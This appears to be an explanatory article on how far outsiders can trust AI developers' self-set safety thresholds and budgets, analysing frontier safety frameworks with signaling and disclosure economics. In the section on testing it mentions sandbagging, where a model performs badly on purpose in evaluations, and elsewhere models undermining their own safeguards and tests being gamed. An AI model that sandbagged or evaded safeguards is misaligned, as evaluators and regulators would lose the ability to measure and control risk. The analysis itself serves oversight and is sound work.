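# Credibility of Safety Budgets and Risk Thresholds That AI Developers Set for Themselves

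## Self-set safety thresholds and safety budgets

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most such risk management is still voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

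Most frameworks are based on a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. Some developers also disclose how much money, staff or computing power they devote to safety work. Developers usually choose their own thresholds and budgets, which outsiders then treat as evidence about how dangerous their models are.

### One commitment from start to finish

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will hold back its release or further training until protections Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

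The developer begins by describing a capability. Karnofsky's "tripwire" is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic's version is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

Developers cannot directly test how much their models would help real terrorists, so they rely on indirect evidence. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, helped novices, checked how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

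Someone then has to judge whether the results show the capability described, which can be hard. Anthropic turned on its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

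The frameworks call these protections safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk from a model. Karnofsky's example needs two of them, because there are two ways to get the dangerous advice. A user may find wording that gets past the model's training to refuse (a "jailbreak"), so the developer must make sure that even a determined user reliably fails. A thief may also copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and undo the refusal training, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, as well as access controls and security controls for the weights.

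In Karnofsky's example, a developer that lacks the safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can protect the model. This probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company activated ASL-3, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

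The hardest part of the commitment to keep is the promise to wait until the required safeguards are ready, and the difficulty depends on what those safeguards are. Anthropic could build the ASL-3 protections alone and at what it called reasonable cost. It expects that the protections for more capable models may be impossible for any single company to build, so its experience with ASL-3 is little evidence of how a developer will behave when it can't build the safeguards alone.

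OpenAI makes two commitments of this type in each of the three fields it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### Where the frameworks came from

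Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that the policy's most notable feature was perhaps its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic argued that this commitment should work because a company that must solve a safety problem before training its next model has a commercial motive to solve it.

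A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea for any developer to adopt. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies.

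The designers had several hopes for these policies, only some of which concerned pausing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature could both accept the scheme. Restrictions would apply only if tests found dangerous capabilities, so each side could expect the results to support its view. This argument depends on accurate tests, as METR said. Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary adoption would let companies try out rules that regulators might later enforce, and would give everyone involved a roadmap of which protections had to exist by when. Anthropic also hoped that its policy would act as a "forcing function" by making launches depend on safeguards, which would press its own staff to finish them, and that competitors would copy the policy.

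Anthropic judges that its policy worked as a forcing function and that competitors adopted similar frameworks, but that thresholds mostly failed to produce the hoped-for agreement about the risks. The spread of frameworks is easier to confirm independently than the first claim, which is a company's judgment of its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

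One of the original hopes for RSPs was that outsiders could use them to judge developers. METR wrote that adopting an RSP should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer is to notice that further scaling has become too dangerous, and to react properly. But METR had in mind a good RSP, which it said should include accountability, meaning that interested parties can verify that the developer is keeping its commitments, third parties can criticise, and the developer does not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. Without those conditions, METR's argument does not support treating an RSP as such a signal.

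METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in the original design it suggested an exception to the promise to stop scaling. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

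### Capability, risk and what safeguards leave over

Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and residual risk are easy to confuse. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected size of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

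An example with invented figures shows how a model's ability and its safeguards affect the residual risk. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and a model without safeguards raises each group's chance of success by one in a thousand. The model then adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one a century. If safeguards keep 95% of these groups from getting the model's help, the residual risk is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 expected attacks a year, or one every two thousand years. If they stop only half of the groups, the residual risk is 0.005 attacks a year, which is ten times as high even though the model's ability is the same.

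A capability threshold applies only to the one-in-a-thousand figure in this calculation. A risk threshold would limit the final result, so a developer would need to estimate every term to apply it, including how many people will try and how often the safeguards will fail. Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, but they have no record of attacks with future models from which to calculate a rate.

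METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Meta uses the term "risk thresholds", but it defines its high and moderate ones by how much a model helps in carrying out a threat, so they are capability thresholds in the sense used here. Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions for flexibility. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

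Even when a threshold includes a number, the number may not measure harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This criterion is precise about replacing labour, but anyone who wants to know the chance of a catastrophe has to estimate it separately.

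Older commitments described residual risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI undertook to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic undertook to keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports on its models' dangers and its safeguards, in which it undertakes to analyse the residual risk for each kind of threat. An outsider who hears that a model is below a threshold therefore learns something about its capabilities, but the developer also makes the separate judgement of how much risk remains.

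### Safety budgets

A safety budget is the money, staff or computing power that a developer assigns to safety work. The money pays for salaries, outside testers, research grants and rewards for people who report flaws. Staff can be specified as a headcount or as a team with a given job. Computing power matters separately because training and running large models uses a great deal of it, and safety researchers who cannot get enough may be unable to run their experiments.

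Even the existence of a safety team can be disputed. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

The usual figure for computing power is the safety compute share, which is safety work's share of a total that has to be named. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. An extra 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses would be a different amount from 20% of all the computing power the company owns.

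Safety frameworks can cover both thresholds and the resources for applying them. Early versions of Anthropic's policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability before deciding that it falls below a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort that real adversaries could be expected to make. Anthropic now makes one of its officers responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy but specifies no amount.

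A budget is also less directly tied to risk than a threshold is, because it measures the resources put into safety work. The same spending can buy a filter that stops nearly everyone or one that stops half.

### Who holds the number

An AI developer can set its own safety threshold, measure its own compliance and decide the penalty for exceeding the threshold. With a speed limit, these jobs are split among a legislature, the police and the courts.

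The developer chooses the number for its own safety threshold or budget. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The law can leave this choice to the developer. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds the framework must describe are those "used by the large frontier developer".

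A developer that sets its own safety threshold also measures itself against that threshold and reports the result, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the measurement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. When OpenAI later proposed common capability limits for the industry, it favoured perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, and published its own models' scores. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, those scores come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

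A developer that sets its own risk threshold can revise it, and Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years. The developer also decides what follows from a result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it.

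There are decent reasons to let developers set their own thresholds and budgets. They know their models best. The science of testing also changes so fast that fixed methods go out of date, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the 1% figure. METR valued voluntary policies partly because companies could try them out and correct them quickly.

The problem is that one company holds all five powers at once. A company that chose its threshold but left the measuring to someone else could still get an unfavorable result, and one that did its own measuring but could not rewrite the rule would have to accept the consequences. A company with all five powers can avoid these constraints by changing whichever part is easiest to change. Anthropic has openly described one such option. When it doubted that it could build certain safeguards alone, it could have defined them so that compliance was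 easy. It declined because this would betray the spirit of the policy, and it rewrote the policy instead, but it had the power to do either.

These problems don't make the published numbers false, but they make them hard for a regulator, insurer or citizen to interpret. It can even be unclear whether a disclosure should raise or lower an outsider's estimate of the risk. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had met the Critical threshold: given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A reader might reasonably become more worried about Astra but somewhat more trusting of a developer willing to declare its own model dangerous. Outsiders also need to judge how far to change their estimate when they learn such a number, or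 learn what share of its computing power a company devotes to safety.

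## When a claim by an interested party is informative

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate given new evidence, shows how much a developer's report should change an outsider's estimate of risk. In a hypothetical case, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then announces that the model is below its threshold. To revise the 10% estimate, the outsider also needs to know how often the developer would say this of a safe model and how often it would say it of a dangerous one.

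Suppose an outsider estimates that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so that 900 of 1,000 such models are safe. Even a safe model will occasionally set off a false alarm, so the developer might report 95% of the safe models, or 855, as below the threshold. If it also reports 20% of the 100 dangerous models as below the threshold, 20 of the 875 reassuring reports are about dangerous models. A reassuring report therefore lowers the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 2.3%. The estimate falls less when dangerous models are more likely to pass.

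| Share of dangerous models reported "below threshold" | Estimate of danger after "below threshold" | Estimate of danger after "above threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the reassuring report is true nine times out of ten but adds no information, because the outsider already expected nine models in ten to be safe. In the middle row, a reassuring report barely changes the outsider's estimate, while an admission triples it.

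A developer can end up in the lower rows without lying. If its testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if it sets the threshold very high, most models that are dangerous will pass. An outsider can't learn this pass rate from the announcement and has to infer it from what the developer stands to gain and how easily someone else could catch a false or careless report.

### Talk that costs nothing

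Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that such statements can carry some information even when they come from an interested party. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

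Economists usually illustrate this with a simple case. The true risk lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outsider wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The developer's preferences have the same form, except that it wants the estimate to be below the truth by an amount b, its bias. If b is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.60, the developer wants the outsider to estimate 0.55.

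Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If outsiders believed them, the developer would subtract 0.05 from each one. Outsiders would learn to add it back, and the developer would then subtract more. Broad ranges avoid this because reporting the next range down would lower outsiders' estimate by a lot, and a developer that wants it only slightly lower will usually prefer to report the true range.

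The bias b determines where the cuts between ranges fall. An outsider who hears a range takes its midpoint as the estimate. A developer whose true risk lies exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its preferred estimate (the cut minus b) must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4b narrower than the one below it. If the narrowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

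For b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the developer can send three distinguishable messages, with cuts near 0.53 and 0.87. The most reassuring message covers more than half of the scale and the most alarming one covers less than a seventh, so the alarming message is more precise. Together, the three messages remove about four-fifths of the outsider's uncertainty, measured by variance. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while with a bias of 0.25 or more the developer could convey nothing.

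This result suggests that coarse labels, such as the three that OpenAI's frontier safety framework allows in each field (below High, High and Critical), may be as much as an interested party can credibly report. Asking the same developer for an exact probability of harm would not give outsiders more information unless they could also check it. The number of labels in OpenAI's framework does not prove anything about the company's bias.

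The assumptions fit AI developers badly in a few places. Outsiders do not know the developer's bias, b, and may not even know its direction. A developer may want its model to look harmless to regulators but powerful to investors. If the wish to impress investors is stronger, its alarming reports become the coarse ones instead of its reassuring reports.

The model also assumes that the developer's preferred estimate rises with the true risk. A company that wants to sell its product may prefer the lowest possible estimate whatever the truth is. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker whose preferences do not depend on the truth is indifferent, in every equilibrium, among all the messages it ever sends. A developer that always gains from a lower estimate can't be indifferent between two messages that lead to different estimates, so its talk conveys no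 information about the risk, however small the gain.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker already knows the truth, but a developer has to decide which tests to run. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the speaker chooses what to learn before speaking, and learning takes resources. The speaker does not spend resources to learn things that it would then withhold. A developer could therefore publish every result it has and still leave outsiders with a coarse picture, because it chose coarse tests.

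### Acts that cost a careless developer more

An act can be informative when a statement is not. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. In his example, one group is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which does not make them more productive. Acquiring an amount y of education requires money and effort worth y from the first group but only y/2 from the second.

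Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants don't acquire the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would acquire it and the employer would learn nothing. The same would happen if y\* were below 1, because the less productive applicants would also gain by meeting the requirement.

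A costly signal is an act that would cost a less careful party so much more than a careful one that the less careful party won't imitate it. In an invented example, a reputation for care is worth $500 million to an AI developer, and each month of delay costs $100 million. When its model crosses a risk threshold, a careful developer needs one more month to finish its safeguards, while a careless one, which has hardly begun, needs twelve. Waiting until the safeguards are ready leaves the careful developer $400 million better off and the careless one $700 million worse off, so only the careful one waits. A one-off safety fund of $200 million would not distinguish them, because it costs both the same and both would gain from paying it.

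Safety budgets are weaker signals than their size suggests, because a rich developer can afford a large one more easily than a poor developer can, so the budget may reflect wealth. Spence noted similarly that the cost of a signal can be related to one kind of ability but not to another. Budgets still carry some information, because safety research has a lower net cost for a developer that wants the results.

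A developer gives up little on the day it publishes a promise to wait if a model reaches a risk threshold. What it gives up when a model actually reaches the threshold is therefore stronger evidence than the promise.

Spence's employers hire many people and later find out how productive each one was, which corrects any mistaken beliefs about how education relates to productivity. Outsiders have less opportunity to correct their beliefs about AI developers' claims, because there are only a few frontier developers and outsiders may never find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

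### Facts that outsiders can check

Some claims are risky to lie about because other people can check them. *Cheap talk models* (2025), a Duke University lecture, contrasts the two main families of theory, cheap talk models, which assume that lying carries no penalty, and disclosure models, which assume that the penalty is infinite, so that a company may stay silent but may not say anything false. The lecture gives 8-K filings, in which American companies report major events, as a case where the disclosure assumption may hold, because others can partly verify them. The assumption fits earnings forecasts less well because a legal "safe harbor" protects the managers who make them. A model's score on a public test resembles an 8-K filing, while a developer's judgement that its residual risk is acceptable is closer to an earnings forecast.

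A seller that cannot lie will find it hard to stay silent, because buyers will assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot print a false number on the label, but it can print a vague one or none. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller expects this and prints the true number. Each seller with slightly better news than the silent ones has a reason to disclose it, a process economists call unravelling.

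Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only unfavourable facts, so full disclosure becomes the salesman's best strategy. Milgrom adds that a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed it by much. An outsider could read "below the threshold" in the same way and, unless the developer publishes the score, should assume that the model is only just below. By the same logic, a developer that does not disclose its safety compute share probably has a small one.

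Those inferences need claims specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can confirm because "best" has no definite meaning. A score on a named test is like the diamond's weight if outsiders can run the test, while a claim that a risk is "acceptable" is more like the doctor's claim. When quality is hard to verify, Grossman's sellers can offer a warranty against something visible, such as a car breaking down. A developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but it could not fully pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

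In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k results out of a larger number, and the salesman reports the k most favourable. If a developer runs 100 tests and summarises ten, an outsider can allow for this kind of selection only if they know how many tests were run.

Milgrom acknowledged that his main result requires a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the alternatives to others. Two later accounting papers showed what happens when disclosure has a cost or when outsiders are unsure what the company knows. A safety score from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely and higher scores better, illustrates both effects.

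Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) models disclosure that harms the company making it, for example by helping competitors. If publishing its score harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, developers that score below 20 will stay silent. Outsiders know this, so they credit a silent developer with 10 points on average, which is what a developer with 20 points would have left after publishing. Silence still suggests a low score, but outsiders can no longer tell a score of 2 from a score of 18. In AI the harm from disclosure can be large, since a detailed account of a biological weapons test might help someone build the weapon.

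*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) drops that cost and assumes instead that outsiders don't know whether the company has any information to disclose. If half of all developers have no test result, those with results below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for developers without one, and outsiders will credit a silent developer with about 41 points. Even when nine developers in ten have a result, those below about 24 stay silent. The model applies to the safety compute share, which a developer may never have worked out, and to dangerous capabilities, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran and then left out of its report.

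Unravelling can also fail when standards are very easy to meet. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that announcing good news can make the sender look bad, as when a professor uses the title in a voicemail greeting. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium when standards are difficult enough or finely graded enough, but when a standard is weak, withholding good news can also be an equilibrium. A developer that doesn't report its result on an easy test may therefore have passed it.

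### Promises about later conduct

A threshold is partly a promise, and the developer may later have less reason to keep it than it had to make it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained this problem, known as time inconsistency, with the example of a flood plain. A government that would prefer nobody built houses there announces that it will not pay for dams. Once people have built houses, though, its best course is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. This can happen without the government making a mistake or changing its goals, because by the time it decides about the dams, its decision can no longer affect whether those houses are built.

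The same sequence can arise with a promise to pause at a threshold. Suppose a promise that outsiders believe gains a developer 4, through lighter regulation and easier recruitment, and pausing loses it 3. Making and keeping the promise yields 1, so a developer planning ahead would want to do both. But by the time the model reaches the threshold, the developer already has the 4, and pausing would only lose it 3. Outsiders who expect the developer to break its promise will not believe it, so the developer gains nothing. Both sides would do better if the developer could bind itself to pause.

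The economist Robert Barro recounts that, before this argument, people who favoured fixed rules based their case on the policymaker being ignorant or serving special interests, and there was no obvious reason to constrain an intelligent and well-meaning one. Kydland and Prescott supplied a reason by treating a rule as a form of commitment. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem appears even in a society of identical households with no conflicts of interest. Similarly, an outsider can regard an AI developer's leaders as sincere and still doubt that they will pause.

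However, Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers know what their policies will do, whereas AI developers set thresholds for models that do not yet exist. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* returns to the flood example and says that discretion is particularly valuable when policymakers have no idea how much rain will fall or which rivers will flood. Discretion also lets a developer replace outdated tests, but outsiders can't easily tell a revision that reflects new knowledge from one made to avoid an expensive pause. The timing of a revision helps somewhat, since a change made long before any model approaches the threshold saves the developer little.

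The St. Louis Fed also points out that policymakers who are relatively independent of politics can resist pressure to go back on their threats. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy after consulting a separate trust. This requirement could work similarly, to the extent that the board and the trust are willing to refuse changes.

### Measures that people try to satisfy

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it to control something. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. Kydland and Prescott draw on Robert Lucas's related argument that people adjust their decisions to the policy in force, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under the next.

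In the earlier example, dangerous models pass the test 20% of the time. Once a launch depends on the result, the developer's engineers have a reason to rework any model that fails. They might remove the tested topics from the training data, or train the model to refuse questions like those on the test, while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place. If half of the dangerous models that would have failed now pass, the pass rate for dangerous models rises from 20% to 60%. After a reassuring report, an outsider who knew this would estimate a 6.6% chance that the model is dangerous, but one who relied on the test's earlier record would still estimate 2.3%. This can happen even if the engineers believe they have made the model safer and every published score is accurate.

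The effect of pressure to lower a test score depends on how closely the test resembles the harm. The pressure is useful if the only way to lower the score is to remove the dangerous ability. Multiple-choice questions about biology resemble the harm less than a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, so they leave more room for superficial fixes. Goodhart's law warns that a test can lose its value under this pressure, but it does not predict how quickly.

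A developer can inflate the share of compute it reports spending on safety more easily than most test scores, because it can change what it counts as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its safety, and a company that outsiders reward for a high share has a reason to count all of that work as safety.

### Why a developer might report honestly anyway

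Developers deal with the same governments, customers and staff year after year, which gives them a reason to protect their credibility. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputations and brand names as private ways to encourage firms to perform their contracts when no outside party enforces them. Spence likewise limited his theory to people who appear in a market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals. He said that more prominent participants could rely on such a reputation, and frontier developers are prominent.

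The strength of this incentive depends on the odds of discovery and on how much the developer values the future. Suppose a company's reputation for honesty brings in $1 billion a year and the company discounts future income at 10% a year, so the reputation is worth $10 billion today. A false reassurance that earned $5 billion would lose money if discovery were certain. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $2.5 billion, so the lie is profitable unless the law adds a large enough penalty. It is also profitable if the company expects the competition to be settled within two years and so counts only two years of income from its reputation.

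False claims about catastrophic risk are hard to discover. Someone who buys a bad car soon finds out, but a dangerous model may never cause a disaster. Suppose a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing one each year and a safe model had none. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous would still see a 9.1% chance after ten years without a disaster. A developer can earn a better-founded reputation for honesty through smaller claims that outsiders can check sooner, such as scores that other laboratories reproduce or reports that appear on the promised date. It is uncertain whether a developer that is honest about those matters would also be honest about a decision worth billions.

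Shared interest is the other reason to trust a developer's claim. The people who run AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe too, and in the cheap talk model a speaker whose interests match the listener's can reveal everything. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides describe the opposite case, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and talk is worthless. Developers and the public are between these extremes. Both want to avoid disaster, but the developer receives much of the profit from a launch while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong, so the developer may accept a risk that they would refuse.

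A developer's bias is probably smallest for the gravest dangers, which threaten it along with everyone else, and larger for harms that fall mainly on strangers. An outsider could therefore reasonably give more weight to a company's statement about losing control of its model than to its statement about fraud committed with that model. In both cases the company may be sincere but wrong, so the outsider still has to ask whether its tests could have found the danger.

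## How a threshold is defined, tested and declared crossed

Whether a developer's tests could have found a danger depends on a series of choices, from the wording of the threshold to the final sign-off. The threshold for helping novices make biological weapons is a useful example because Anthropic and OpenAI describe it in similar terms.

### The wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High level in biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Here, "counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do using only the tools available in 2021. The matching threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the phrase "significantly help".

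Neither company says how much help is meaningful or significant. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, its developer could call the help large, because the chance has tripled, or negligible, because nearly every novice would still fail. A developer that requires a lot of help before calling it meaningful will report the crossing late and give false reassurance. The fixed comparison with 2021 helps OpenAI detect gradual increases. If it compared each model only with the one before it, each increase might look small even as the total grew large.

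Developers also choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for dangers that meet five conditions, including that it can measure them. It puts help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards on a separate research list without such levels. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's Senate Bill 53 has a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

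The differences between companies are larger in other fields. Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026, that of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026, and OpenAI's from April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its version, but the company still applied the old one that October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). DeepMind's cyber wording below comes from its September 2025 version, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

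| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic training make and use known types. Higher level: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel one. | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle without people. | The minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm by assisting a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, plus a lower level for significant harm. |
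| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal. | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Research abilities that, if poorly managed, may reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. |

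In its earlier policy, Anthropic said that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in February 2026. Outsiders therefore can't infer anything about how well Anthropic's models can attack computers from the lack of a declared crossing. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

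For AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI both use a multiple of the normal rate of progress, which is two for Anthropic's threshold and five for OpenAI's Critical threshold. In Anthropic's example, the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Five times the normal rate would mean about 59,000-fold growth in a year. A company whose rate of progress had tripled because of AI could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's multiple, although it might still meet OpenAI's alternative test of a superhuman research agent.

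### From a test to a score

The developer next decides which models to test. DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it believes the version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A series of modest updates could therefore add up to a dangerous ability between assessments.

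The choice of tests can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A quiz on laboratory methods may raise a false alarm, because a novice with all the right answers may still fail in the laboratory. A set of tests that leaves out one route to a weapon may miss the danger. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for chemical weapons too, so it could overlook a model that was unusually good at chemistry. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

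Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability. DeepMind tries to give its models suitable supporting software and computing power, but it acknowledges that other people may put in significantly more effort than its own testers do. For AI research, it doesn't expect any outside group to try much harder than it does, so it may also look at how much its models speed up its own work. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Too little effort by testers and sandbagging both lower scores, which makes a model look safer than it is.

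Someone must also decide what score counts as crossing a threshold. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A developer in this position can see the results before it decides what they mean. If it wants to release the model, it will be tempted to set the cutoff just above the model's score.

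### The margin, the judgement and the signature

A safety margin allows for growth in a model's ability between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a developer measures the buffer in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and tests its models each time effective compute has grown fourfold. A model just short of the warning level could then gain a further fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 to cover errors in the tests themselves. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it judged the science too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The new version of the policy called instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities, which will make the margin too small if they are too low.

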